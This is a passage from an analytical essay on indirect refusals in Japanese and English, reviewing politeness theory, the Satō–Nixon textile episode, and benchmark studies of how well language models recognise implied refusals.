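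The refusal studies don't settle this. Noguchi's and Henstock's results fit Ide and Matsumoto, because wording varied with rank, but Brown and Levinson also expect more care with a superior. A better test would keep the same boss and vary the size of the request. If only rank matters, the wording should stay the same whether the boss asks for ten minutes or a whole weekend.

Separating honorifics from indirectness resolves part of the disagreement. 申し訳ございませんが、お引き受けできません (*mōshiwake gozaimasen ga, o-hikiuke dekimasen*), "I am terribly sorry, but I cannot accept", is very formal but refuses directly. 今日バイトなんだよね (*kyō baito nan da yo ne*), "I've got work today, you see", is casual and can refuse without saying so. A listener who treats formality as a sign of hidden reluctance will therefore misread a great deal of ordinary Japanese. Ide and Matsumoto explain the verb endings well, but they say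 less about why someone mentions a shift at work instead of saying no. The idea of face is still useful for explaining that choice.

### Hall's theory

A more popular explanation comes from the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall, whose *Beyond Culture* (1976) distinguishes high-context communication, which leaves much of the meaning to shared background and situation, from low-context communication, which puts most of it into words. Japan became the standard example of a high-context culture, while the United States is usually classed as low-context. On this account, "Saturday is a little…" is enough to refuse because both people already know what such a reply means and why nobody wants to finish it.

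Hall's distinction describes messages well. For example, a married couple can settle whether to leave a party with one glance, while a contract between strangers may run to forty pages. Using the distinction to rank whole countries is much harder to justify. Peter Cardon examined 224 articles on Hall's theory in business and technical communication journals from 1990 to 2006. According to the summary in the blog post *BIB_11* (2010), he concluded that the theory had no empirical support, and he recommended that researchers develop instruments to measure context and study more countries. In *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?*, Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011) reviewed research that used the country rankings and found that most of it relied on inadequate evidence and that the results were often contradictory. They judged the rankings "flawed or, at best, very limited".

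The theory can also become circular. If the evidence that Japan is high-context is that Japanese people refuse indirectly, then calling Japan high-context doesn't explain the refusals. British and American speakers hint too, as the previous sections showed. In *‘High-context’ small cultures everywhere*, Holliday reports seeing such behaviour in all sorts of groups rather than in particular national cultures.

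In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference directly. They asked full-time employees in Japan and the United States to write three emails to a boss in their own language, and analysed the emails of 86 Japanese and 89 American participants. One email asked for leave at short notice, one disagreed with a plan, and one turned down a new project. Participants wrote the first email alone and had an AI draft available for the other two. The researchers counted "high-context markers" per 100 words, including hedges, implied refusals, apologies, thanks and softened requests.

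In the emails written without AI, the Japanese participants scored significantly higher. This is evidence of a difference, and it comes from working adults rather than students. But Sakai and colleagues found that the difference came mainly from intensifiers such as "sincerely", polite forms of request, and apologies. They don't list implied refusal among the main causes. For example, "I sincerely apologise, but I cannot take this on" would score well for its intensifier and apology, even though it is an outright refusal.

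Other features of the design limit what the experiment can show about hints. Only about a third of the emails written without AI were refusals, and participants writing those were instructed to explain that they couldn't take the project. One bilingual coder scored the Japanese emails in English translation. The score combines indirectness with apologies and courtesies because the researchers found the two hard to separate, so a Japanese email could gain points from a routine greeting. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Japanese office email is more deferential than American office email, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that Japanese writers leave more of their meaning unstated.

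A low-context AI draft lowered the Japanese participants' scores by 3.70 markers per 100 words, and a high-context draft raised the Americans' by 4.90. Drafts in the style typical of the participant's own country changed scores by only 0.23 and 0.53. Sakai and colleagues conclude that culturally mismatched drafts have more influence. However, much of this difference is to be expected because, on average, more than 85% of the words in each group's finished emails came from the draft, so people whose own style already resembled it had little to change. The tone of such an email may therefore reflect the software more than the employee.

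Participants also said which of their two drafts felt more natural or appropriate. Among the Japanese, 49% chose the high-context draft, 19% chose the low-context one, and most of the others found both equally natural. Among the Americans, 30% chose the low-context draft and 22% chose the high-context one. The two drafts dealt with different situations, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Still, about a fifth of each group preferred the style supposedly typical of the other.

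### Did Satō refuse Nixon?

Takahashi and Beebe's introduction recounts a famous case of a missed Japanese refusal. President Nixon asked Prime Minister Satō Eisaku to limit exports of Japanese textiles, and Satō replied 善処します (*zensho shimasu*), roughly "I will deal with it appropriately". From a politician, they explain, this is a polite refusal. Nixon was given the translation "I'll take care of it" and was furious when nothing happened. The speaker at the session summarised by the American Translators Association suggested that a better translation could have spared Japan the "Nixon shocks" of 1971, when the United States opened relations with China and ended the dollar's convertibility into gold.

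Takahashi and Beebe date the exchange to 1974, but Satō had left office in 1972. He and Nixon discussed textiles at their summit in November 1969. The historian Osamu Ishii compares the two governments' records of that summit in his history of the textile dispute, *第2次日米繊維紛争（1969年‒1971年）* (石井, 2009). In the American record, Satō vows to work hard for the agreement Nixon wanted and adds, "Please trust me." Nixon replies, "Good enough", and they shake hands. In the Japanese record, Satō is more guarded and asks Nixon to trust that he will do his best.

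Neither passage contains *zensho shimasu*. Ishii notes that "do my best" comes close to it, and wonders whether the Foreign Ministry changed the wording afterwards. He thinks the rumour of a bad translation is poorly founded, partly because the American interpreter, James Wickel, was a specialist who had worked at many such meetings.

Documents from before and after the summit also suggest that Satō made a promise. The Office of the Historian's *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon*, which Nixon received before the second day's talks, describes Satō as holding himself "personally responsible" for a comprehensive agreement. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's adviser, told him that the section on textiles had been arranged with Satō in advance. The Japan Times' *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (2011), which draws on declassified Japanese papers, reports that Satō failed to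 honour the agreement and then told a diplomat to seek a secret meeting with Kissinger.

According to Ishii, Satō objected on the second day to the "comprehensive" limits that Nixon wanted, so the Americans may have heard more agreement than he meant to give. He may also have used the famous phrase on some other occasion. Untranslatable politeness is a kinder explanation than a broken promise, but the records fit a promise that Satō couldn't or wouldn't keep much better than a refusal that Nixon failed to recognise.

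### What "Japanese" reveals about one speaker

Knowing which language someone is speaking helps a listener a good deal. For example, a listener who doesn't know that *chotto…* can be a complete answer in Japanese will wait for the rest of the sentence. Knowing the speaker's nationality helps less, since the Japanese students who wrote in Spanish refused almost as directly as Spaniards.

Even the language can't settle what one person means. Suppose a colleague puts off answering a proposal, and beforehand it seemed equally likely that she would refuse or be undecided. Takahashi and Beebe's averages of 4.3 and 1.5 uses of avoidance in twelve refusals mean that at most 36% of the Japanese refusals and 12.5% of the American ones contained any. Suppose also that 30% of undecided people would put off answering, whichever language they speak. The chance that she is refusing is then:

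- in Japanese, 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.30), or about 55%
- in American English, 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.30), or about 29%

On these assumptions, knowing the speaker's language helps, but a listener who took every Japanese postponement as a refusal would be wrong almost half the time. This result depends on the 30%, which is only a guess. If undecided Japanese speakers also postpone nearly three times as often as undecided Americans, the two probabilities are equal and knowing the language doesn't help.

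Other facts may be more useful. A junior employee answering a director has more reason to avoid "no" than a director answering a junior employee, and old friends may not avoid it at all. If the colleague says *kentō shimasu* and adds that the committee meets on Thursday, she is probably still considering the proposal. If Thursday passes and she doesn't mention the proposal, a refusal becomes more likely.

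## Can language models work out an implied no in English?

Good language models usually recognise an implied no when researchers show them a short English exchange and ask what a reply meant. In tests published in 2026, they still did worse than people, especially when the meaning depended on the situation or the exchange came from a real conversation. It is less clear whether models that can pick the right interpretation from a list would also reply in a way that fits it.

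### Yes, no or the latte

The simplest kind of test comes from Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*. They used 600 exchanges in which an indirect reply means either yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies, "I have to work", much as Ben mentioned his exam. The researchers turned each exchange into two sentences, identical except that one ends "which means no" and the other ends "which means yes". A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so they could check which version it found more likely. For Juan's reply, the model is right if

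P("… which means no") > P("… which means yes")

Guessing would score 50%. The method is lenient because the model only has to rank "no" above "yes". It might have written neither word if it had been free to continue the sentence.

Multiple-choice questions reveal more about why a model goes wrong. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, used questions in which each wrong answer represents a different kind of mistake. In one, Leslie asks Jane about a man she saw her with last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The model has to explain the reply by choosing one of four answers, which are roughly:

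1. Jane doesn't want to talk about the man.
2. Jane thinks this is the best latte in town.
3. The man makes unbelievable lattes.
4. A coffee break is a bad time to discuss men.

The first answer is correct because Jane has refused to answer by changing the subject. A model that chooses the second has understood her sentence literally but missed her refusal. Jane may well love the latte, but that doesn't explain why she praised it just then. The third would make her reply relevant, but nothing in the story supports it, and a model might choose it only because it mentions both the man and the latte. In the fourth, Jane is avoiding the subject, but for a reason the story doesn't give.

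### Results from 2022 to 2024

Most of the models that Ruis and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. Those trained only to predict text scored between 51% and 61% when they saw no examples first, with GPT-3 at 58%. People averaged 86%. OpenAI's models with further training on a wide range of instructions scored just over 70%. A later version of the paper added GPT-4, which scored 82%, and matched the human average with 86.5% when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning.

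Models kept getting one item wrong because the reply sounds like a no but means yes. Someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." There is a bus, so the answer is yes, with a warning. Given five examples without any reasoning, GPT-4 answered no under all six wordings of the prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, it got five of the six right.

Both models and people often had more trouble when a reply depended on the situation. "Some", in answer to "You know all these people?", nearly always implies "not all". But recognising "I've gotta get up early" as a refusal of a nightcap takes some knowledge of drinking, sleep and mornings. Most excuses that people use to refuse also depend on the situation.

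Hu and colleagues found that the largest of their seven models did nearly as well as people on some tasks but did worst on humour, irony and the category that includes Jane's latte. When the best models were wrong, they mostly chose the literal answer, as people did. The best models still did reasonably well on most tasks when the researchers shuffled the words of the stories. People would probably struggle to follow a shuffled story, so the models may have been relying partly on words that hint at the answer.

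A yes/no test can't properly classify an answer like "Only if I finish early". One of the fourteen tasks in *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) has five labels: yes, no, yes with conditions, somewhere in the middle, and other. The best of Meta's Llama 2 models labelled 74% of the indirect answers correctly. Google's Flan-T5 reached 87%, but it had been trained on the dataset that supplied the questions. The researchers call one type of error the "polite decline", in which the model fails to recognise a no that the speaker tactfully implies.

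Two other results from that task show that scores alone reveal little. Under one scoring method, six Llama 2 models all scored exactly 48%, probably because each gave the same label every time. When the researchers added a sentence explaining what the speaker meant, the best Llama model's score rose only to 82%. Its remaining errors can't all be failures to work out the hint, since the prompt had already explained it. Some may come from overlapping labels, such as "yes with conditions" and "in the middle".

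### Same question, different situation

"I have to work" is such a common way to refuse an invitation that a model could learn that it means no without considering the circumstances. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) makes this harder by keeping the wording fixed and changing the situation. Its example is "Have you done your homework?" A stern father who asks this while his daughter is playing a video game means "stop playing and do it". A panicked student who asks her classmates means "I haven't done mine". A teaching assistant who has just noticed he posted the wrong assignment may be hoping the answer is no.

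Each item gives a question, a situation and five possible meanings. The wrong answers would all make sense in some other situation, so a model can't pick the right one from the wording of the question alone. GPT-4o wrote most of the questions and the situations. Arai and Ren then gave the items to 62 people and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five agreed. They tested twelve models on 400 of the harder ones.

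| | Correct on the 400 harder items |
|---|---|
| People | 88% |
| OpenAI o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45% |
| Guessing | 20% |

The gap between people and models comes partly from how Arai and Ren chose the items. An item could count as hard because models and people had disagreed about it, so models were bound to do badly on them. On the full set, GPT-4o scored about 82%, although it may have had an advantage on situations it wrote itself.

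Arai and Ren found that models often gave one detail too much weight or assumed hostility that people did not see. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for it to be turned down. People thought the parent wanted less noise, but a model interpreted the request as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

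These errors are the opposite of the 2022 ones, in which models interpreted text too literally. For example, a model might treat a user's plain question about the length of an email as a complaint that it is too long.

Every item in DRInQ is a question, so few of them resemble a reply to an offer, but a question can still be an indirect objection. In one scenario, a friend suggests eating in after several nights at home, and the other asks with a raised eyebrow, "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" She means that she would rather go out. The scene description already states this, so a reader hardly needs to interpret her question. Writers of such tests have to include enough context to make one meaning clear without stating it outright.

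### Real telephone calls

People who invent exchanges for a test usually leave out everything except the hint. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, compared 144 such exchanges with 50 passages from recorded telephone calls. They showed each model the conversation and a proposed interpretation, and asked whether the interpretation was true or false. In one call, someone says they live close to the golf course, and the proposed interpretation is that they play golf near home.

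| | Constructed exchanges | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 81% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 59% | 78% |

Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B are small enough to run on a laptop, and their much higher scores than GPT-5.4 on telephone calls are more likely to reflect a bias towards answering "true" than better understanding. The correct answer was always "true", so a model with that bias did well whether or not it understood anything. Even without seeing the conversations, Gemma accepted 92% of the interpretations from the telephone calls. An even smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B, scored zero in every category because it always preferred "false".

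GPT-5.4's low score may partly reflect caution. Someone who lives near a golf course is more likely to play there, but a strict reader could refuse to call it "true" that they do. The human score is based on an easier standard. People rated how likely each interpretation was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted an item as correct if its ratings were, on average, above the raters' own averages. Half the items each person rated had a follow-up remark undermining the interpretation, which would have lowered those averages.

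The comparison between the two columns is more reliable because the scoring was the same in both. GPT-5.4 trailed people by 10 percentage points on constructed exchanges and by 34 on telephone calls. The second figure is rough because there were only 50 calls, but it suggests that constructed exchanges overstate how well models would recognise an implied no in ordinary conversation.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues checked whether models became less confident in an interpretation after follow-up remarks cancelled or weakened the implicature. On constructed exchanges, GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so 82% of the time, compared with 97% for people. On telephone calls, the figures were 36% and 92%. The gap on telephone calls is probably too large, because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten answers. If all ten rejected the interpretation before the follow-up, its confidence could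 not fall further, and the researchers counted that as a failure.

A model that is slow to revise its interpretation could keep treating a user as unwilling after she has changed her mind. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is the newest model in either study, and later models may do better.

### Replying to what someone meant

An assistant normally has to write a reply rather than choose from a list of interpretations. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) took four categories of story from Hu and colleagues, including the category with the latte story, and asked models to write what the listener would say next.

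To score the replies, they first had GPT-4 write two others for comparison. One responds to a speaker who states the real meaning openly, and the other to a speaker who means the words literally. When Kelly says she has a list of a million books to read this summer, for example, a listener who understands the exaggeration might tell her it sounds like a great plan. One who takes her literally might be amazed at her ambition. GPT-4 then judged which of the two the model's reply resembled more. A reply counted as correct if

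similarity(reply, response to the real meaning) > similarity(reply, response to the literal meaning)

On average, the five models' replies fitted the real meaning only 50–55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did worse than chance in the latte category, though they were better at picking the right explanation for the same sort of remark from a list. In one story about a bad date, a speaker tries to change the subject by mentioning the pleasant day, and models failed to notice.

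Open replies are harder than multiple-choice questions partly because the model has to think of the right interpretation and then use it, rather than just recognise it among the options. When Yerukola and colleagues gave models the speaker's real intention and named the figure of speech, the best model, Mistral-Instruct, reached 75%. Its remaining errors came from failing to use that information. Asking models to work out the intention before replying helped much less, raising Mistral-Instruct to 60%.

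The scoring is especially questionable for refusals. If Jane had said openly that she didn't want to talk about the man, Leslie might have replied, "Sorry, none of my business." If Jane had only been praising the coffee, Leslie might have said, "I'll have to try one." But a tactful Leslie who understood the refusal could also say, "I'll have to try one", and drop the subject, which the scoring would count as a misunderstanding. Some of the worst results may therefore come from replies that did what Jane wanted, though a reply that asked about the man again would be a clear failure.

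It is uncertain whether newer models have closed this gap. All five models in the 2024 study were open, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and today's leading assistants are far more capable. The two 2026 benchmarks don't settle the question because they score only whether a model chooses the right interpretation. Arai and Ren acknowledge that this can only approximate the ability to reply well. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues considered having models continue the conversations, but decided against it because people would have had to judge every continuation.

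Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, found that people preferred replies from models whose prompts drew attention to the user's implied intent. This is some indirect evidence that the models had room to improve, because the extra guidance should have made little difference if they were already making full use of users' hints.

### Bystanders with nothing at stake

Only a small share of the items in these tests are refusals. For example, "They're still looking" is an implied no to "Have you found him yet?", but it isn't a refusal. Many of the exchanges in PUB concern tastes and habits, such as whether someone reads science books. The main scores don't separate refusals from these other answers, so a model could score well overall and still be poor at recognising refusals.

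A single accuracy figure also gives the same weight to missing a refusal and to mistaking a yes for a no. Suppose a test has 100 exchanges, half meaning yes and half meaning no, and a model gets 86 right. It may have made seven errors of each kind, or it may have recognised every yes and missed 14 of the 50 noes. An agent with the first pattern of errors would sometimes hold back when the user wanted it to go ahead, whereas one with the second would act against the user's wishes in 28% of the cases where the user had implied a no.

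Tests also tend to leave out the replies that are hardest to interpret. DRInQ includes only items on which at least four in five people agreed, which would exclude the Chinese reply *zaishuo*, since it divided native speakers almost evenly. Ruis and colleagues deliberately kept ambiguous items but labelled each one yes or no. Neither label fits a user's reply of "Hmm, maybe, let me think about it" when an agent offers to email her landlord.

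In all these tests, the model reads a conversation between other people, such as Esther and Juan, and the prompt either indicates that Juan's reply needs interpreting or asks the model to speak for Esther. An assistant talking to its own user gets no such cue, and the user may be turning down the assistant's own proposal. Mistakes also have different consequences. Wrongly concluding that Juan is coming to the party affects no one, but an agent that misses the user's implied no about the landlord may send the email.

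## Can language models recognise a Japanese refusal?

The main Japanese evidence comes from companies' answers to investors, which are very different from a colleague saying "Saturday is a little…". Most of the leading language models matched experts' labels for 50% to 60% of those answers. But very few of the answers are refusals, and a program that labelled every answer a weak commitment might have scored about as well.

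### Answers to investors

*EBISU* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 94 questions and answers from published records of earnings briefings and shareholder meetings at two Japanese banking groups and two trading companies. It includes only exchanges with one question on one topic. Two experts in Japanese finance labelled each answer on a five-point scale, from strong commitment (+2) to strong refusal (−2), and a senior expert settled disagreements. The experts followed a guideline with examples at each level, such as these.

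| Label | Company's answer | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| +2, strong commitment | 来期は増配を実施します (*raiki wa zōhai o jisshi shimasu*), "We will raise the dividend next year" | A definite action with no conditions |
| +1, weak commitment | 環境が整えば、検討を進める考えです (*kankyō ga totonoeba, kentō o susumeru kangae desu*), "If conditions are right, we intend to move ahead with considering it" | A positive intention with a condition attached |
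| 0, neutral | 現時点では明確な見通しは示せません (*genjiten de wa meikaku na mitōshi wa shimesemasen*), "We can't give a clear outlook at present" | Neither a commitment nor a refusal |
| −1, weak refusal | 現時点では配当方針を変更する考えはありません (*genjiten de wa haitō hōshin o henkō suru kangae wa arimasen*), "At present we have no intention of changing our dividend policy" | A refusal that may not be permanent |
| −2, strong refusal | 株式分割を行う予定はありません (*kabushiki bunkatsu o okonau yotei wa arimasen*), "We have no plans to split our shares" | A refusal with no sign of flexibility |

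The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers to which both experts gave the same label, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. The mix of labels in a later version of the data implies a chance agreement of about 40%. If the same was true here, the experts agreed on about 93% of the answers.

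The models received less guidance than the experts because their prompt named the five labels but left out the guideline's rules and examples. The prompt therefore didn't specify where a weak refusal ends and a strong one begins, which may explain some of the gap between models and experts.

### What the labels measure

Both refusals in the table are fairly explicit. The first is weak mainly because of the words "at present", so the scale measures how final a refusal is more than how indirect it is. Another of the guideline's weak refusals is closer to an everyday hint: 足元では難しいと考えていますが、今後は検討します (*ashimoto de wa muzukashii to kangaete imasu ga, kongo wa kentō shimasu*), "We think it is difficult for now, but we will consider it in future." It uses *muzukashii* ("difficult"), which can be a refusal by itself, though here the company also makes clear that the answer for now is no.

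The best-known polite refusal in Japanese business, *kentō shimasu* ("we will consider it"), is hardly tested. The guideline lists 検討中 (*kentō-chū*, "under consideration") as a sign of a neutral answer, and it classes a conditional promise to "move ahead with considering" something as a weak commitment. A model that read either one as a polite refusal would be marked wrong, even if the company never intended to do anything.

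Many of the positive answers aren't acceptances either. One of the guideline's weak commitments is "we expect earnings to keep growing", which is a forecast. Investors often ask for information rather than propose something, which leaves the company nothing to accept or refuse.

Some labels also depend on what the investor wants. The guideline lists "we have no intention of changing our policy" as a sign of strong commitment when it directly answers a question about policy. The weak refusal in the table is almost the same sentence, with "at present" and "dividend" added. Both labels can make sense, because the same words can reassure an investor who fears a dividend cut and disappoint one who wants an increase. But the experts are also instructed to judge the content of the answer and not the intent of the question, so it is unclear how they should label such cases.

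### How the models scored

Peng and colleagues tested 22 models. These are the results for the strongest models and those most relevant to comparing English and Japanese training.

| Model | Correct on the 94 answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Swallow-70B (Japanese-adapted) | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4% |
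| Qwen-14B | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% |
| nekomata-14b (Japanese-adapted) | 2.1% |

With only 94 answers, a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the top five models are too close to rank.

Poor understanding alone can't explain the lowest scores, because picking one of the five labels at random would be right about 20% of the time. GPT-4o got three of 94 answers right. It may have chosen the right label for many more but written it in a form that the scoring program didn't accept, for instance with extra words around it.

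Something similar may have affected other models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored zero on EBISU's other task, extracting financial terms from company reports, while the much older GPT-4o did reasonably well. One possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) on each response, because a model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it answers. If so, GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Flash's scores on the commitment task may also be too low.

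Japanese-adapted models did not reliably do better than the models they were based on. Llama-3.3-Swallow, a version of Llama with further training on Japanese text, got three more answers right than the original. Nekomata-14b, a Japanese adaptation of Qwen-14B, got two right compared with Qwen's six, though counts this small are weak evidence of how well a model understands Japanese. A version of nekomata with extra training on finance did no better.

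### A larger set with thirteen refusals

The public dataset now appears to be larger than the one in the paper. The Ebisu Benchmark Team's *Dataset Card for JF-ICR* still gives the total as 94 items, but Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) downloaded 253 in April 2026 for *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*. They suspect the card is out of date, and warn that their results will be less certain than they look if some of the 253 are variants of the same exchange.

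The 253 items consist of 29 strong commitments, 139 weak commitments, 72 neutral answers, 11 weak refusals and 2 strong refusals. Refusals make up only 5% of a test that Peng and colleagues present as measuring the recognition of commitment and refusal. Someone who labelled every answer a weak commitment would be right 54.9% of the time.

With a balanced prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.7%, about seven points above that figure. GPT-5.4 (56.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (55.3%) scored barely above it, and Qwen3-235B, which Peng and colleagues had also tested, fell just below it at 54.2%. Chang and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models might score higher with it on. None of the differences between models remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

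Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well models recognise refusals, because a model could miss all 13 and lose only five percentage points. Chang and colleagues also recorded each model's score on its worst category. The highest such score across all their prompts and settings was 36.4%. Given the sizes of the five categories, that must be four of the eleven weak refusals, so even in that run the model missed seven. Eleven items are far too few for a general estimate, but nothing in the scores suggests that models are good at this part of the task.

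### Do models mistake refusals for weak agreement?

Peng and colleagues claim that models trained mainly on English often take indirect refusals and deliberate non-commitment for acceptance or weak agreement. They compared the average label each model assigned, using two pairs of models of the same size.

| | English-centred model | Japanese-adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Llama-3.3-70B: +0.98 | Llama-3.3-Swallow-70B: +0.84 |
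| 14 billion parameters | Qwen-14B: +0.38 | nekomata-14b: −0.85 |

In both pairs, the English-centred model gave more positive labels. But to tell whether it was too positive, a reader needs the average of the correct labels, which Peng and colleagues don't report. The label counts for the larger dataset allow an estimate:

(29 × 2 + 139 × 1 + 72 × 0 − 11 × 1 − 2 × 2) / 253 = 182 / 253 ≈ +0.72

If the original 94 answers had a similar mix, the two larger models, Llama and its Japanese version, were too positive by 0.26 and 0.12. Qwen-14B was too negative by 0.34, the opposite of what the claim predicts. It is also an odd choice as an example of an English-centred model, because the Chinese company Alibaba trained it on a great deal of Chinese text.

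Nekomata is an even worse comparison. Its average of −0.85 would mean that it classified almost every answer as a refusal, in a set that probably contains only a few. It was right about two of the 94 answers, so its average can't serve as a standard for how a model with good Japanese would interpret them.

Of the two remaining models, the original Llama's labels add up to 92 across the 94 answers and the Japanese version's add up to 79. The difference is equivalent to the original labelling 13 answers one step higher, but the totals don't show which answers differed. Mistaking all 13 refusals in the larger dataset for weak commitments would raise the average there by only 0.11, less than half of Llama's estimated excess. Llama could also have reached its average by treating most neutral answers as weak commitments, without misreading any refusals.

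Elsewhere in the paper, Peng and colleagues say that models frequently confuse refusals with neutral or hedged answers. This error is usually less harmful than mistaking a refusal for weak agreement, because an agent may ask again if it classifies the user as undecided, but may go ahead if it classifies her as weakly agreeing. The paper has no table of the labels the models gave to the actual refusals, which would show how common each error is. The claim is plausible and consistent with Llama's average, but the published figures don't establish it.

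### Taking "positive consideration" literally

Chang and colleagues give an example of an answer that is hard to label. An investor asks whether the company would consider raising its dividend next term. The company replies that it takes the point seriously and 前向きに検討させていただきます (*maemuki ni kentō sasete itadakimasu*), "will consider it positively". The benchmark labels this a weak commitment, but many people who deal with Japanese companies would suspect a polite brush-off.

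The researchers tested how much the instructions matter by giving the four models several versions of the prompt. In a "literal" version, they told the models to classify only the surface meaning of the words and not to infer a refusal from politeness. In a "pragmatic" version, they told the models that *kentō sasete itadakimasu* is typically a polite deflection, to be labelled −1, and that the "positive" form is −1 or 0. This version also listed *zensho shimasu*, the phrase from the story about Satō and Nixon, as usually a non-answer.

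Changing the prompt altered between 17% and 30% of the labels, depending on the model, most often from weak commitment to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most labels. The models can evidently apply either interpretation when told which to use. This doesn't show that they would choose the right one unprompted, because the pragmatic prompt supplied much of the interpretation.

The result also doesn't show that the models have two separate ways of understanding Japanese, because the prompts differed in length and examples as well as in approach. When Chang and colleagues compared the balanced prompt with a very short one that gave no advice about Japanese customs, the models changed their labels about as often as in the original comparison.

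The two groups of researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. In EBISU's guideline, "there are various views, and we will refrain from commenting" is neutral, because the company hasn't rejected any course of action. Chang and colleagues' pragmatic prompt classes a similar phrase, お答えを控えさせていただきます (*o-kotae o hikaesasete itadakimasu*, "we will refrain from answering"), as a strong refusal. Both labels are reasonable, because a company that won't discuss a merger has refused to answer the question but may still go through with the merger.

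Dividends and share splits are public, so researchers could look up how many companies that promised an investor "positive consideration" later did what the investor asked. That would give evidence of how often the phrase means no. Nobody seems to have done this in these tests, and the experts labelled the answers without regard to what happened next.

### A program that only matches phrases

In a later competition based on the same task, a program with no language model labelled 49 of 50 answers correctly. *Fin_Agent at FinEval 2026* (Rashid, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program searches each answer for set phrases and adds points to the five labels. For example, 難しい (*muzukashii*, "difficult") adds 2 points to weak refusal and 0.7 to strong refusal, while an expression such as "we have decided" adds points to strong commitment. The program then chooses the label with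 the highest total.

Simple matching misclassifies negative phrases that aren't refusals, so Rashid and colleagues added exceptions. The program treats 変更はありません (*henkō wa arimasen*, "there is no change") as confirming an existing plan, although the phrase ends in *arimasen*, as many refusals do. The program still doesn't adjust for investors' questions that propose something negative, such as cutting the dividend.

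The phrase-matching program scored almost perfectly on the competition's answers but did much worse on 26 answers from the 253-item set, chosen to include as many categories as evenly as possible. It was right on only 27% to 38% of them, depending on its settings, which suggests that at least some answers in the larger dataset need more than a list of phrases. Rashid and colleagues think the competition's answers were probably shorter and had clearer signs of decision or refusal. A model could likewise do very well on such answers by recognising stock phrases, but fail when a company avoids them.

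### Completing a refusal

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) uses J-PragEval, a benchmark that covers honorifics, omitted subjects, the speaker's in-group and indirect refusals. Its 56 refusal items ask a model to complete a refusal suitably, so they test how the model refuses, not whether it recognises someone else's refusal. Each item describes a situation in two versions, and the model has to prefer a suitable continuation over an unsuitable one, such as a direct refusal that is grammatical but rude.

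Braun measured the preference by how probable the model found each continuation. Longer continuations tend to have lower probabilities because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Indirect refusals are usually longer than direct ones, so Braun used the average per token:

score = (1/n) × log P(continuation | situation)

where n is the number of tokens in the continuation.

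Braun tested only one model, TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model. On the refusal items, it preferred the correct continuation in none of the 56 cases under one version of the situation and in one case under the other. It reportedly switched its preference between versions in 43% of items. These figures are inconsistent, because a model that chose wrongly almost every time in both versions should have switched almost never if the correct continuation stays the same, or almost always if it changes. This may be because Braun corrected the switching rate for length but not the other two figures.

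Braun also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two versions of each situation using the model's internal activity. It was right about 95% of the time. This doesn't establish that the model represents whether a situation calls for a direct or an indirect refusal, because the two versions also differed in other wording that the probe could have picked up. Braun attributes the poor refusal result to the design of the items and plans to rewrite them, so that result isn't good evidence that even this small model handles refusals badly.

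Better items would still test whether a model can produce refusals, which is a different skill from recognising them. A foreign employee may understand *chotto…* but never use it. A model can learn from business emails to write elaborate Japanese apologies and still not recognise a user's half-finished sentence as a refusal.

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, also studied how a model writes Japanese. They had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails from English and asked 50 native speakers to judge the tone. They concluded that prompts with cultural guidance can improve the translations. But one of their examples concerns recognition. A manager asks whether a report will be ready by five o'clock, and a Japanese colleague who has doubts replies 可能です (*kanō desu*), "It is possible", which could sound like a promise if translated literally.

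But *kanō desu* is also an ordinary way to confirm that something can be done, so a model that always treated it as reluctance would often be wrong. Like DRInQ, a fair test would put the same reply in two situations, one where the colleague has nearly finished the report and one where she has just received twenty new pages of figures.

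## What happens in Persian, Hindi, Korean and other languages?

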